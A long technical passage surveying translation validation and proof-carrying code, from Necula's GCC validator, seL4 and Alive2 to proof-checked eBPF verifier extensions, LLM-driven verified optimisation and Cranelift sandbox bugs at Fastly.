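Loops make the comparison difficult because they can run any number of times. A *simulation relation* solves this with a set of entries, each of which pairs a point in the source with a point in the output and lists equations between the two programs' variables. An entry is correct if the two programs behave alike whenever they start from those points in states that satisfy the equations.

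The example below simplifies one from Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*. The program fills an array `a` using a global variable `g`:

```
Source:                       Output:
  i = 0                         j = 0
  while i < n:                  if n > 0:
    a[i] = g * i + 3              h = g;  w = 3
    i = i + 1                     do:
  return i                          a[j] = w
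                                    j = j + 1;  w = w + h
                                  while j < n
                                return j
```

The compiler has moved the reading of `g` out of the loop, and it has replaced the multiplication with a running total, `w`. The simulation relation has three entries:

| Point in the source | Point in the output | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| start | start | same n, same memory |
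| before the write to a[i] | before the write to a[j] | same n, same memory, i = j, h = g, w = g × i + 3 |
| return | return | same memory, i = j |

The validator follows both programs from each entry to the next one they reach, and checks the equations there:

- **From the start.** The source enters its loop if 0 < n and the output if n > 0, which is the same condition. On entry i = j = 0, h = g, and w = 3 = g × 0 + 3. If neither program enters the loop, both return 0.
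- **Around the loop.** Since i = j and w = g × i + 3, both programs write the same number to the same cell. Both counters then grow by 1, so the two loop tests agree. The new value of w is w + h = g × i + 3 + g = g × (i + 1) + 3, as the entry requires for the next pass.
- **Out of the loop.** The counters are equal and so are the memories, so both programs return the same result.

By induction, the programs agree for every value of n. If a compiler bug had started `w` at 0, the first check would have required 0 = 3 and failed.

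One step needs an extra assumption. The equation h = g still holds after an iteration only if writing to a[i] doesn't change `g`. The program never compares i with the array's length, so a large n could make the loop write past the end of the array and overwrite `g`. C leaves such a write undefined, and GCC, the GNU compiler, assumes that it doesn't happen. Necula's validator makes the same assumption, because otherwise it would reject a legitimate optimisation.

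### A validator for GCC

A compiler could output the simulation relation, but Necula wanted to leave GCC unchanged, so his validator works out the relation from the program before and after each pass. It first matches the branches in the two versions. It then executes each stretch of code symbolically, with formulas in place of numbers, and collects the equations that must hold for the results to agree. In the example, the return values agree only if i = j, and the writes to the array agree only if w = g × i + 3.

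The validator took about 10,500 lines of code, roughly the size of a single GCC pass. Necula ran it while GCC compiled its own source code, which had 5,909 functions, and the Linux kernel. These are the failure rates for GCC's source code:

| Optimisation | Branches not matched | Equations not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying branches | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Reusing repeated calculations | 1.5% | 3.5% |
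| Loop optimisations | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Assigning registers | 0% | 0.1% |
| Reordering instructions | 0% | 0.01% |

Necula counted these failures as false alarms. One pass typically produced about 1.6 million equations, so 3% of them is nearly 50,000. For some optimisations, about a tenth of the functions raised a false alarm. Necula intended his validator for testing compilers, so a person has to investigate every alarm.

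He also tried it on an older version of GCC with two known bugs, one in register assignment and one in loop unrolling, which copies a loop's body several times to save jumps. The validator caught both, but when it flagged the unrolling bug, it also raised three false alarms in a program of only 100 lines. Validating a pass took about four times as long as running it, and the validator didn't cover GCC's parser or final machine-code generation.

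### From C to binary in seL4

The seL4 kernel was an unusually good subject for translation validation because its C code already had a machine-checked proof of correctness. That proof depended on the compiler being correct. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) removed this dependence by showing that the kernel's ARM machine code refines the C code. The properties proved of the C code, including security properties, therefore also hold for the binary.

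They compared the C directly with the finished binary, without looking at GCC's intermediate steps:

1. An existing tool turns the C code into the same formal model that the earlier seL4 proofs use.
2. A decompiler turns each machine-code function into a mathematical function, and proves that this function matches a detailed model of the ARM processor.
3. Further tools convert both versions into one simple language of assignments, branches and calls.
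4. A search program looks for matching points in the loops, and a checker turns the remaining claims into formulas for two SMT solvers, which are automatic provers for formulas about numbers, bits and arrays.

Undefined behaviour was less of a problem here than for Necula, because the validator could rely on earlier proofs that the kernel never, for example, follows a null pointer or overflows a signed integer.

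Sewell and colleagues validated the kernel at two of GCC's optimisation levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof attempt failed | 0 | 18 |
| Left out | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Of the 26 functions left out at level 1, 21 control the hardware directly and had also been omitted from the original proof of the C code. The kernel normally uses level 2, and dropping to level 1 for the proof made system calls 15–20% slower. Most of the 18 failures at level 2 occurred because GCC had restructured a loop so heavily that the search found no matching points.

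Nobody has to trust GCC any longer, but the guarantee now depends on the SMT solvers, the ARM model and the validation tool. Part of the conversion in step 3 was also unproved. The team had to change the kernel's source slightly, mostly to remove unused padding bytes from data structures.

The team later built a version for 64-bit RISC-V processors, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*. But the tool has needed continual maintenance. Sewell and colleagues had to adjust how it handled the stack each time they changed GCC versions, and by September 2025 it had fallen behind both seL4 and GCC. *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) described a rewrite with a finished checker but an unfinished search program. Pnueli and colleagues were right that a new compiler version doesn't invalidate a validator, but it can stop the validator from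 finding proofs.

### Alive2 and bounded loops

LLVM is a collection of components shared by compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift. Most of its optimisations work on a common intermediate language. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a validator for this language that requires no changes to LLVM.

LLVM distinguishes two kinds of undefined behaviour. Some operations, such as dividing by zero, allow the program to do anything from then on. Others produce a special value called *poison*, which spreads through later calculations and is harmless unless the program uses it for something critical, such as choosing a branch. Leaving aside some further complications, the output of an optimisation must follow these rules:

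- If the source divides by zero or does something equally serious, the output may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the output may return any value.
- If the source returns an ordinary value, the output must return the same one.

Alive2 turns the two versions of a function into a formula and uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the new version does something the original doesn't allow. One bug it found involved adding four signed 8-bit numbers, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, where every addition gives poison if it overflows. LLVM changed this to (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*) so that the processor could do two additions at once. If *a* = *c* = 100 and *b* = *d* = −100, the original's running total is 100, 0, 100 and then 0, so it never overflows. The new version computes 100 + 100 = 200, which is above the signed 8-bit maximum of 127, so it returns poison instead of 0. The developers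 fixed the bug by letting the new additions wrap around.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's tests and found 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen of these came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that were meant to fail. The researchers reported 47 bugs, of which LLVM's developers and the Alive2 team had fixed 28 by the time of publication. Some bugs existed because LLVM's manual was ambiguous and different parts of the compiler followed different readings, so the work also led to eight corrections to the manual.

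Alive2 handles a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times, and it ignores runs that need more passes, so it can miss a bug that appears only in a later pass. For instance, if an optimisation processes 32 array elements at once, Alive2 needs 64 copies of the original loop body to cover two passes of the new loop. More copies also make the formulas harder to solve, so more checks run out of time or memory.

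Lopes and colleagues accepted this limit because they wanted no false alarms. That is sensible for a bug-finding tool, but a host that relied on Alive2 could accept a wrong translation. Coverage of real programs was also patchy. When the researchers compiled five applications, the optimiser made about 24,400 changes to functions. Alive2 passed 22% of these changes, ran out of time on another 22% and found violations in 84. About half used features it didn't support.

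Proof by induction can cover every pass of a loop, but someone has to find the invariant. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), Liao, Xu and colleagues give this job to a language model, and the proof assistant Lean checks the result. In one of their examples, the source computes *x* = ⌊*n*/*a*⌋, then repeatedly subtracts *b* from *x* and counts the subtractions in *q*. The optimised version has no loop and returns ⌊*n*/(*ab*)⌋. The main part of the invariant is:

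> *q* + ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ = ⌊*n*/(*ab*)⌋

Each subtraction raises *q* by 1 and lowers ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ by 1, so their sum stays the same. When *x* falls below *b*, ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ is 0 and *q* is the answer.

Their system, Trivet, proved or refuted 27 of 28 such loop transformations, but it could handle only cases where the optimiser replaces a single simple loop with loop-free code. It also proved all 30 valid loop-free transformations on ordinary fixed-size integers, while Alive2 proved 20 within two hours each. Half of the 30 were cases Liao and colleagues had picked because Alive2 couldn't finish them in 10 seconds. On the other half, Alive2 took less than a second each and Trivet typically took almost eight minutes, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first.

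### CompCert and proved validators

CompCert, the verified C compiler from the first section, uses validators in a few of its passes. Assigning variables to registers shows why. Finding a good assignment is a hard search problem, and practical algorithms use complicated shortcuts. Checking an assignment is much easier. Consider this code:

```
x = read();  y = read()
z = x + y
return z
```

The program needs the values of x and y at the same time, so they must be in different registers. It doesn't need x after the addition, so z can reuse x's register. A validator only has to confirm that no two variables share a register while the program still needs both values.

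CompCert's developers left the search algorithm unproved and proved that if the validator accepts an assignment, the resulting code behaves like the original. If the validator rejects the assignment, the compiler stops with an error. A bug in the search can make the code slower or stop a compilation, but it cannot make the output wrong. The developers can also replace the search algorithm without changing the proof. Unlike Alive2 or the seL4 tool, this validator has a machine-checked proof.

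The best-known evidence for what these proofs achieve comes from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. If several compilers translate the same program and the results differ, at least one compiler has a bug. In 2011 Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, quotes their finding that every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code. According to Sewell and colleagues, the five bugs in CompCert were all in its unproved front end, which reads the C source. CompCert was also the only compiler whose code generation the testers could not break, despite considerable effort. The study is old and of little use for judging today's GCC or LLVM, but it is good evidence that the proof worked for the parts it covered.

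CompCert is still being developed. Version 3.18 came out in August 2026, and the German company AbsInt sells commercial licences, mainly for high-reliability embedded systems. CompCert optimises code less aggressively than GCC. Sewell and colleagues tried it on seL4 but found it unsatisfactory, because its formal definition of C might differ from the one in the seL4 proofs, especially where the kernel deliberately breaks the C standard. Heiser (2021), commenting on *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code*, adds that CompCert made the kernel much slower than GCC did and that industry prefers GCC.

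### Language models as optimisers and translators

A validator doesn't depend on how the new program was produced, so a language model can take the compiler's place. Many systems that use a model this way rely on tests, but the model's output can pass tests without preserving the original program's behaviour. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the graphics-processor programs that one test-based system had accepted.

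Other systems use bounded checks. LLM-Vectorizer, VecTrans and LLM-VeriOpt check a language model's rewrites with Alive2, so their guarantees for loops cover only a fixed number of iterations. Alive2 accepted 38.2% of LLM-Vectorizer's test programs. T-LLM, which combines a different bounded checker with a language model as judge, accepted 33.8% of the cases it should have rejected.

Ye and colleagues instead require a full proof. Their coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, is given a function *f* written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The agent must write a faster function *f*′ and prove that *f*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*) for every valid input *x*. Lean checks the proof in a fresh copy of the project, so the agent cannot alter the original function or add axioms. The original function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one.

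The agent produced faster versions of 156 out of 189 small functions and proved them equal to the originals. The median speedup over all 189 was only 12%, but a few gains were much larger. One function finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying both to include and to skip each element, which can take about 2ⁿ steps for *n* elements. The agent replaced this with a table that needs about *n*² steps, and the new version ran more than 4,000 times faster. To prove the two equal, the agent showed that each query to the table gives the same answer as the corresponding recursive call. These equalities play the same role as the equations in a simulation relation.

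To test larger programs, Ye and colleagues had agents translate applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, then optimise 17 of them. The agents made 92 proved rewrites, which sped up 47 of 51 test scenarios, with an overall average speedup of 12%. The optimised Lean programs still ran at only about 15% of the originals' speed. The proofs cover only the optimisation step. Ye and colleagues checked the translations into Lean by testing, so a translation error could survive into the final program. Users must also trust Lean's own compiler.

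*HEIMDALL* (2026), by Dasu, Kumar and colleagues, checks translations produced by a language model. The model translates eBPF programs, small extensions to the Linux kernel, from C into Rust, which has stronger safety checks. Ordinary compilers turn both versions into eBPF bytecode. A tool then executes the two symbolically, and the SMT solver Z3 checks that they make the same changes to shared data and send the same output to applications. If the check fails, the model gets the counterexample and tries again. The system proved 96 of 102 translations equivalent, and most of the other checks ran out of time or memory. The proofs depend on Z3 and on a hand-written model of the kernel functions that the programs call.

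Dasu and colleagues require the C and Rust versions to agree only on runs that don't trigger a listed safety bug in the C code, and they use separate checks to reject unsafe Rust. Full equivalence would have required the Rust versions of some of these programs to reproduce security bugs in the C code. For example, the C version of `mountsnoop`, which reports disk-mounting operations, leaves part of each report unfilled, so data from earlier reports leaks out. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced this leak when it translated the program into Rust.

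## Linux kernel extensions: from in-kernel analysis to supplied proofs

The kernel only had to check the proofs that came with the 1996 packet filters. eBPF, the Linux system for running user-supplied programs inside the kernel, must instead find a safety argument for each program itself. An application passes compact bytecode to the kernel. An analyser called the verifier rejects the bytecode unless it can establish that the program stays within its permitted memory and eventually stops. The kernel then translates accepted bytecode into machine code and runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the arrival of a packet. eBPF programs balance network traffic, block denial-of-service attacks and trace the behaviour of other software.

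Producers therefore don't have to supply any evidence, but the kernel, the most sensitive part of the system, has to perform a difficult analysis. *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) reports that the verifier's main source file had about 10,000 lines in 2021 and was still growing.

### Ranges instead of values

The verifier cannot try a program on every possible input. It uses abstract interpretation, which means stepping through the program with descriptions of values in place of the values themselves. One kind of description is an interval, [*a*, *b*], which stands for every whole number from *a* to *b*. Each instruction has a rule for computing the interval of its result:

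- [*a*, *b*] + [*c*, *d*] = [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]
- [*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]

If the result might overflow, the rule gives the widest possible interval.

A rule is sound if the interval it returns contains every value that can occur, and precise if that interval contains few others. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues describe a program in *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* that keeps the two lowest bits of a number and uses the result as an index into a four-byte array. The index is always 0, 1, 2 or 3. A rule that returned [0, 3] would let the program pass. A rule that returned [0, 8] would also be sound, but the verifier would have to reject the program.

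The verifier keeps four ranges of possible values for each register, because the same bits can represent a signed or an unsigned number and the program can use all 64 of them or only 32. It also records which individual bits have known values. It follows each path from a branch separately, and rejects the program if it hasn't finished after processing a million instructions.

Some rules are hard to get right. Suppose that *x* is between 142 and 145 and *y* is between 13 and 15. A bitwise AND of the end points gives results from 1 to 14, but other values fall outside that range: 144 AND 13 is 0, and 143 AND 15 is 15. A verifier that used [1, 14] would let a program read past the end of a 15-byte array.

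### Safe programs rejected, unsafe programs accepted

Intervals lose any connection between two registers, as they did for the array loop in the first section. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, illustrate this with a program that stores two records of function calls, one after the other, in an 800-byte buffer:

```
n = get_stack(buffer, 800)          write up to 800 bytes
if n < 0: stop                      a negative n means an error
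get_stack(buffer + n, 800 - n)      use the space that is left
```

The function returns the number of bytes it wrote, so *n* is between 0 and 800. The second call can write no further than byte *n* + (800 − *n*) = 800, so the program is safe. The verifier computes the range [0, 800] for the starting point and [800, 800] − [0, 800] = [0, 800] for the length. Their sum is [0, 1600], so the verifier rejects the program.

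The verifier could track relations between registers, but this would make it slower and more complicated. Its developers have added some special cases, such as recording that one register is a copy of another. Programmers get around rejections by rewriting their source code or turning off compiler optimisations, though a new compiler version can undo these fixes.

Bugs cause the opposite failure. A vulnerability from 2018, CVE-2018-18445, involved an instruction that takes the lowest 32 bits of a register and shifts them right. The verifier's rule did these two things in the wrong order. Nelson and colleagues show the effect on a short program:

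| Instruction | Real value of r2 | Verifier's value |
|---|---|---|
| r2 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| shift r2 left by 31 | 2³² | 2³² |
| take the lowest 32 bits and shift right by 31 | 0 | 2 |
| subtract 2 | −2 | 0 |

The lowest 32 bits of 2³² are all zero, so the correct result on the third line is 0. The verifier shifted first and got 2. If the program then adds r2 to the address of an array and writes there, the verifier approves a write to the first byte, while the processor writes two bytes before the array. An attacker could reach further by multiplying r2 by a large number first, because the verifier's value would still be 0.

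In their September 2021 talk, Nelson and colleagues counted ten published vulnerabilities in the verifier so far that year. The Rutgers University group behind the work on interval rules has since built Agni, a tool that tries to prove the verifier's rules sound and generates a misbehaving program when it can't. Agni checks the verifier itself, while the projects below check evidence about each program.

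### Exoverifier and VEP

Nelson and colleagues proposed replacing the verifier with a proof checker. According to the abstract of their talk, *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*, the kernel would contain only a definition of safety and the checker, and both would stay the same however sophisticated the analysis became. Their prototype, Exoverifier (or ExoBPF in the talk), used the logic of the Lean proof assistant. It defined a safe program as one that never gets stuck, as Appel's group had done for the Sparc.

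Applications could choose how to find their proofs. Nelson and colleagues built two generators. The first was an analyser that imitated the Linux verifier, using the same kinds of intervals and bit records, but came with a general proof that it accepts only safe programs. A certificate consisted of this general proof and evidence that the analyser accepts the particular program. The faulty shift rule from 2018 would have made the general proof fail. The second generator turned the program into a Boolean formula for an automatic solver. It could handle a wider range of programs, but its proofs were larger and slower to check.

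For one example program, the two parts of the certificate had these costs:

| | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| General proof about the analyser | 28 MB | 7.5 seconds |
| Proof about the program | 8 kB | 1.3 seconds |

A host could check the general proof once and reuse it, but 1.3 seconds is still hundreds of times longer than Necula and Lee's checker needed for a packet filter. The prototype also left out some of the verifier's other work, such as rewriting programs to protect against Spectre attacks, which exploit processors executing instructions ahead of time. Nelson and colleagues saw further obstacles to adoption in the need to put a Lean proof checker in the kernel and maintain proof generators written in Lean.

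*VEP* (2025) describes a toolchain that uses a simpler proof language and requires more work from the programmer, who annotates a C program with conditions and, where necessary, loop invariants. A C verifier first checks the annotations using an SMT solver, which also writes proofs. A special compiler then translates the code, annotations and proofs into bytecode form. Finally, a small checker in the kernel verifies each proof without a solver.

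The proofs spell out very small steps. For example, the solver takes 138 lines to prove that if 0 ≤ *x* < 100 and the program adds 1 to *x*, then 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 100 afterwards.

Because VEP works from C, it can report errors in terms the programmer understands and reject mistakes that happen to be harmless in the bytecode. In one example, a function writes up to 20 bytes into a one-byte buffer declared just before a 20-byte buffer. If the compiler puts the buffers next to each other, the extra bytes land in the second one and do no damage outside the program's own data. Linux 5.10 accepted this program, but Linux 5.15 rejected it. VEP always rejects it, because another compiler could arrange the buffers differently.

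VEP's designers count only the bytecode checker as trusted. Strictly, a host must also trust the checker's description of the kernel functions that programs call and the kernel's translation of bytecode into machine code.

### BCF: proofs only where the verifier gets stuck

Exoverifier and VEP would both have required Linux to replace a verifier that thousands of existing programs depend on. The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) keeps that verifier and requires a proof only when it is about to reject a program. Hao Sun of ETH Zurich outlined the idea to kernel developers in *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof for an Enhanced Verifier* (2024). Sun and Su's paper on the full system won a best paper award in 2025 at SOSP, an operating systems conference. In November 2025 Sun sent Linux developers a series of 17 patches titled *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*.

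When a check fails, BCF takes five steps:

1. The kernel works backwards from the failed check to find the instructions that affect it.
2. It goes through those instructions again, recording each result as an exact formula. It also records the branch conditions along the path.
3. It forms a condition that would allow the analysis to continue, for example that a memory access stays within bounds or that the path can never occur.
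4. It pauses and sends the condition to an ordinary program outside the kernel, where the SMT solver cvc5 looks for a proof.
5. It checks the proof and resumes the analysis with the improved information.

Sun's letter works through a program like this one, slightly simplified here:

```
     w0 = random 32-bit number
     w1 = w0
     w1 = w1 >> 31           fill all 32 bits with the sign bit
     w1 = w1 AND -134
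     if w1 > -1, go to end
     if w1 != -136, go to end
     r1 = r2                 r2 has no value yet
end: return 0
```

The shift turns w1 into 0 if the random number is positive or zero, and into −1, which is 32 ones in binary, if it is negative. After the AND, w1 is either 0 or −134. The first test sends 0 to the end, and the second sends −134 there. The program never reaches the line that reads r2, so it is safe.

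The verifier rejects it anyway. After the AND, it records that each 1 bit of −134 may now be 0 or 1, but not that these bits must all be equal. In binary, −136 is −134 with a single 1 changed to 0, so it fits the verifier's description. The verifier continues along the path where w1 = −136 and finds that r2 has no value.

BCF lets *s* stand for the random number and writes w1 as the formula *t* = (*s* >> 31) AND −134. The path can occur only if *t* ≤ −1 and *t* = −136. A person can rule this out by considering two cases. If *s* is not negative, *t* is 0, so *t* ≤ −1 is false. If *s* is negative, *t* is −134, so *t* = −136 is false. The solver's proof takes 715 steps and 17,244 bytes. Once the kernel has checked the proof, it drops the impossible path and accepts the program.

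Sun's original program has nine instructions, or 72 bytes of bytecode. The proof is about 240 times as large, a far higher ratio than for the 1996 filters. But most of BCF's analysis needs no proof, and some proofs are much shorter. The one Cai and colleagues give for the 800-byte buffer has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its main step cancels *n* and −*n* to show that the second write ends at byte 800.

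### Results and the maintainer's questions

With BCF, Linux accepted 403 of 512 programs that the ordinary verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the kernel checked the largest in about 3 seconds. Sun said the checker had about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for an SMT solver. He also argued that the checker would be easier to maintain than the verifier. A new feature in the verifier can affect how it handles every instruction, while the checker's 50 proof rules are independent of one another.

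But BCF adds to the trusted computing base. The kernel still relies on the whole verifier, so a program that exploits a faulty rule like the one from 2018 would pass without a proof. The new code that builds the formulas must also be correct, as the verification-condition generators had to be in earlier systems. BCF was designed to stop the verifier from rejecting safe programs, and a bug in it could lead the kernel to accept more unsafe ones.

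Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, replied on 14 November 2025, noting that this was not yet a review. He asked why the results covered only 512 of the roughly 1,500 program files in Sun's collection. Many of the failures looked alike to him, and he asked what gaps the verifier had beyond the three examples in the paper. If a few patterns cause most of the rejections, developers could fix them inside the verifier, and Linux might not need BCF.

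Sun replied the next day that there were 1,588 files, many compiled from the same source with different compiler settings. He had reduced them to 512 by keeping only those that the verifier processed differently. He had not managed to sort all the failures by cause, so he offered a rough list of 13 error messages instead.

Sun analysed several more cases by hand. In one, a program checks that the lower half of a register is at most 499, then uses the register's lowest nine bits as an index into a 501-byte area. The index is safe, but the verifier allows for values up to 511 because the program made the check on a copy. One of Sun's other explanations is wrong. The program takes a number between 0 and 255, subtracts 4 and continues only if the result is at least 2. Sun concluded that the number must be at least 6, so a later branch for 0 could never run. But the comparison is unsigned, so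 0 − 4 wraps around to 4,294,967,292 and passes the test. The branch may be impossible for some other reason, but a sound proof checker would not have accepted this argument.

Linux does not appear to have merged the patches by the end of 2026, and no second version seems to have followed. Its developers have continued to improve the verifier directly. They adopted a more precise multiplication rule from Shachnai and colleagues. In May, bpfconf (2026), an invitation-only workshop for eBPF developers, scheduled sessions on loops and on detecting impossible branches.

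Yusheng Zheng and Sun proposed a related idea in *Safely Optimizing eBPF for Hardware and Workloads* (2026), a talk scheduled for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October. They would let the kernel run machine code from any compiler. The producer would supply an eBPF program that simulates the machine code, and the existing verifier would check the simulation. They reported that applications ran up to 1.83 times as fast.

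### Bugs in the proof checker

Sun reported that automatic tools had found no memory errors in BCF. In November 2026 Cai and colleagues reported 13 previously unknown bugs in its checker, which they found while trying to describe it formally. Some of its rules for rewriting formulas were false. For some proof steps, the checker read the premises but accepted the producer's conclusion without testing it. Other bugs made the kernel access memory outside the intended buffers. Cai and colleagues forged certificates that exploited these bugs to get unsafe programs accepted.

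The false rewriting rules resemble the false typing rule in Special J, and Cai and colleagues used a remedy similar to Appel's. They wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the kernel's condition cannot be satisfied. Keel stores its rewriting rules in a table, and each rule needs its own proof. Further proofs show that the C code follows the Lean version, makes no memory errors, and uses time and memory in proportion to the size of its input.

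In tests on 1,891 separate certificates, Keel accepted every one that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker rejected. Keel was also 1.3 times as fast overall. A host must still trust the C compiler and the part of the verifier that builds the conditions.

Cai and colleagues also describe Proof-Carrying BPF, which is closer to the original form of proof-carrying code. The compiler runs its own copy of the verifier, finds where the verifier gets stuck, and puts the necessary proofs in the program file. The host then doesn't need a solver or have to pause during verification. But the compiler's copy presumably has to match the host's verifier closely, or the proofs won't be the ones the host needs.

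### The Munich proposal

A group at the Technical University of Munich wants to move all proof search out of the kernel. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes a certificate that contains loop invariants, pointer bounds and relations between values, together with the steps that justify them. The in-kernel checker would use a small set of rules designed for eBPF, without a solver or a general-purpose logic like Lean's.

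Loops should benefit most from supplied proofs. Suppose a program reads *n* bytes of a packet after checking that *start* + *n* ≤ *end*. In each iteration it reads the byte at *p*, then adds 1 to both *p* and a counter *i*. The certificate could supply the invariant *p* = *start* + *i*, which together with *i* < *n* gives *p* < *end*. The checker would need only one pass over the code to confirm the invariant, while the Linux verifier may have to explore the loop repeatedly.

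The group has a prototype for a subset of eBPF. Fink reports that checking certificates works particularly well for larger programs, but gives no figures and calls the results preliminary. A full version would need a safety policy covering every kernel function that eBPF programs can call, and somebody would have to update the policy as the kernel changes. Fink presents this as a central part of the research problem.

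Fink submitted the proposal as a talk for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference. In August the conference website listed it as "Not scheduled", and it is unclear whether the group presented it.

### Is the verifier a security boundary?

Fink calls the verifier "the security boundary for eBPF" because it determines whether untrusted programs are safe, but Starovoitov disagrees. In February 2026 Yeoreum Yun suggested using a processor feature to block eBPF programs from most kernel memory, so that a mistake in the verifier would do less harm. Yun cited several vulnerabilities from 2020 to 2023. Starovoitov replied, "None of them are security issues. They're just bugs" (Alden, 2026, *No hardware memory isolation for BPF programs*). Yun answered that bugs which had led to memory corruption justified a second barrier.

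Starovoitov's position depends on who can load programs. eBPF's designers originally hoped to let ordinary users load them, but doing so now usually requires administrator rights or the CAP_BPF permission. A reader's comment under Alden's article quotes Starovoitov as writing that this permission "is effectively root", meaning that it amounts to full control of the machine. An administrator who wants to damage the kernel can usually do so by loading a kernel module, which no verifier examines.

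The same reader asked why the verifier then has to be in the kernel at all. A developer could run it beforehand, like any other tool for finding bugs. Some researchers want to remove it altogether. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that the verifier has become a liability and proposes writing extensions in safe Rust with light run-time checks. *Slaying the BPF Verifier* (Gattani, 2026) describes a newer version of the Rex framework from Google that does more of the checking at compile time. The kernel would then have to trust the Rust compiler, or whoever ran it.

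Another reader pointed out that some machines accept only signed kernels and modules, so even an administrator cannot load arbitrary kernel code. A verifier bug on such a machine could give an administrator powers the owner meant to withhold, so Starovoitov's argument is stronger for ordinary servers than for locked-down ones. An attacker may also take over a process that has CAP_BPF but few other permissions.

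As Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and Kogias explain in *KrakenGuard*, a process with the CAP_BPF permission can attach programs to many parts of the kernel and use them to spy on other software. These programs could spy without making any forbidden memory access, so a proof of memory safety would not make it safe to give CAP_BPF to untrusted users.

The dispute affects which benefit of supplied proofs matters most. If only trusted administrators load programs, the main benefit is that the kernel accepts more safe programs, and a forged certificate is less of a threat. BCF fits this situation, and Sun's last patch enables it only for privileged users. If Linux ever let ordinary users load eBPF programs again, it would need much stronger evidence that the verifier and proof checker were correct.

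### Programs written by AI agents

At bpfconf in May 2026, Starovoitov led a session called "BPF in the agentic era", and the developers returned to the subject the next day. Two other prominent eBPF developers, Borkmann and Fastabend (2026), proposed a talk for the October conference about using eBPF to protect running systems from newly discovered security flaws. Many machines wait a long time for a patch and a reboot, while an eBPF program can take effect immediately. Borkmann and Fastabend call an AI agent working closely with a human operator the "natural author" of such programs. Their platform, shirudo, uses signed eBPF programs instead of its own configuration language because they find that agents work better with code.

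An agent whose program fails verification has to work out why, and the verifier's error messages have made this difficult. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied 235 rejections and found that the messages show where verification stopped, not where the verifier lost the information it needed. In the 800-byte buffer example, the error would point to the second call, although the verifier had already lost the connection between the two numbers when it computed 800 − *n*.

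Linus Torvalds merged a redesign of these messages for Linux 7.3 in August 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c*. An error now comes with notes on the source code and the sequence of events that led to the rejection, which should help people and AI agents repair their programs.

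## Proof-carrying code in the Cranelift compiler, 2023 to 2026

A host type-checks a WebAssembly program before running it, but it must then trust the compiler that turns the program into machine code. Cranelift is that compiler for Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly outside the browser. Cranelift's developers added an experimental feature that they called proof-carrying code in late 2023 and deleted it in March 2026. The feature was meant to take much of the compiler out of the trusted computing base.

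### A sandbox bug at Fastly

The cloud company Fastly runs WebAssembly programs from many customers inside one operating system process and gives each running program its own region of memory, called its heap. Fastly avoids run-time bounds checks by spacing the heaps more than 4 GiB apart, which is further than a 32-bit address can reach. The gaps contain guard pages, which are addresses with no memory assigned to them. Isolation then depends on the compiler calculating every address correctly.

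In April 2021 Fastly's engineers noticed crashes at addresses that no customer's code should have been able to reach. The cause was the bug mentioned earlier in which a compiler saved a 32-bit address on the stack and restored it as a negative number. In *Prevent Wasm Compiler Bugs Early*, iximeow and Fallin, two of the engineers, trace it to a combination of two optimisations in Cranelift:

1. Before adding a 32-bit address to the heap's 64-bit starting address, the compiler has to fill the upper 32 bits with zeros. Many 32-bit instructions on Intel processors do this anyway, so Cranelift left out the separate step.
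2. When Cranelift ran out of registers, it saved only the lower 32 bits of the address. On reloading them, it filled the upper half with copies of the top bit.

An address 3 GiB into the heap therefore became an address 1 GiB before it. A program could not reach another heap this way, but it could reach the previous program's stack and global variables.

The engineers built a working exploit. Because of an unrelated mistake in Fastly's configuration, any exploit needed a very large constant in a load or store instruction. They scanned every program uploaded while the bug was present and found none that could have exploited it.

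A similar bug followed in 2023. A program with an array of 8-byte elements might multiply an index by 8 in 32-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 2³². Cranelift moved the multiplication into the load instruction, which uses 64 bits and doesn't wrap around there. For an index of 2²⁹, the offset should have been 0, but the machine code used 4 GiB. Fallin reports in *Full-Stack Correctness in Wasm* (2025) that a program could reach up to 34 GiB beyond its memory, and that bugs of this kind still appear about once every two years despite extensive testing.

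### VeriWasm

One response is to check the finished machine code. In 2021, Johnson, Thien and colleagues presented a tool for this, VeriWasm, in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* ("trust, but verify"). VeriWasm checks the output of Lucet, an earlier WebAssembly compiler built on Cranelift.

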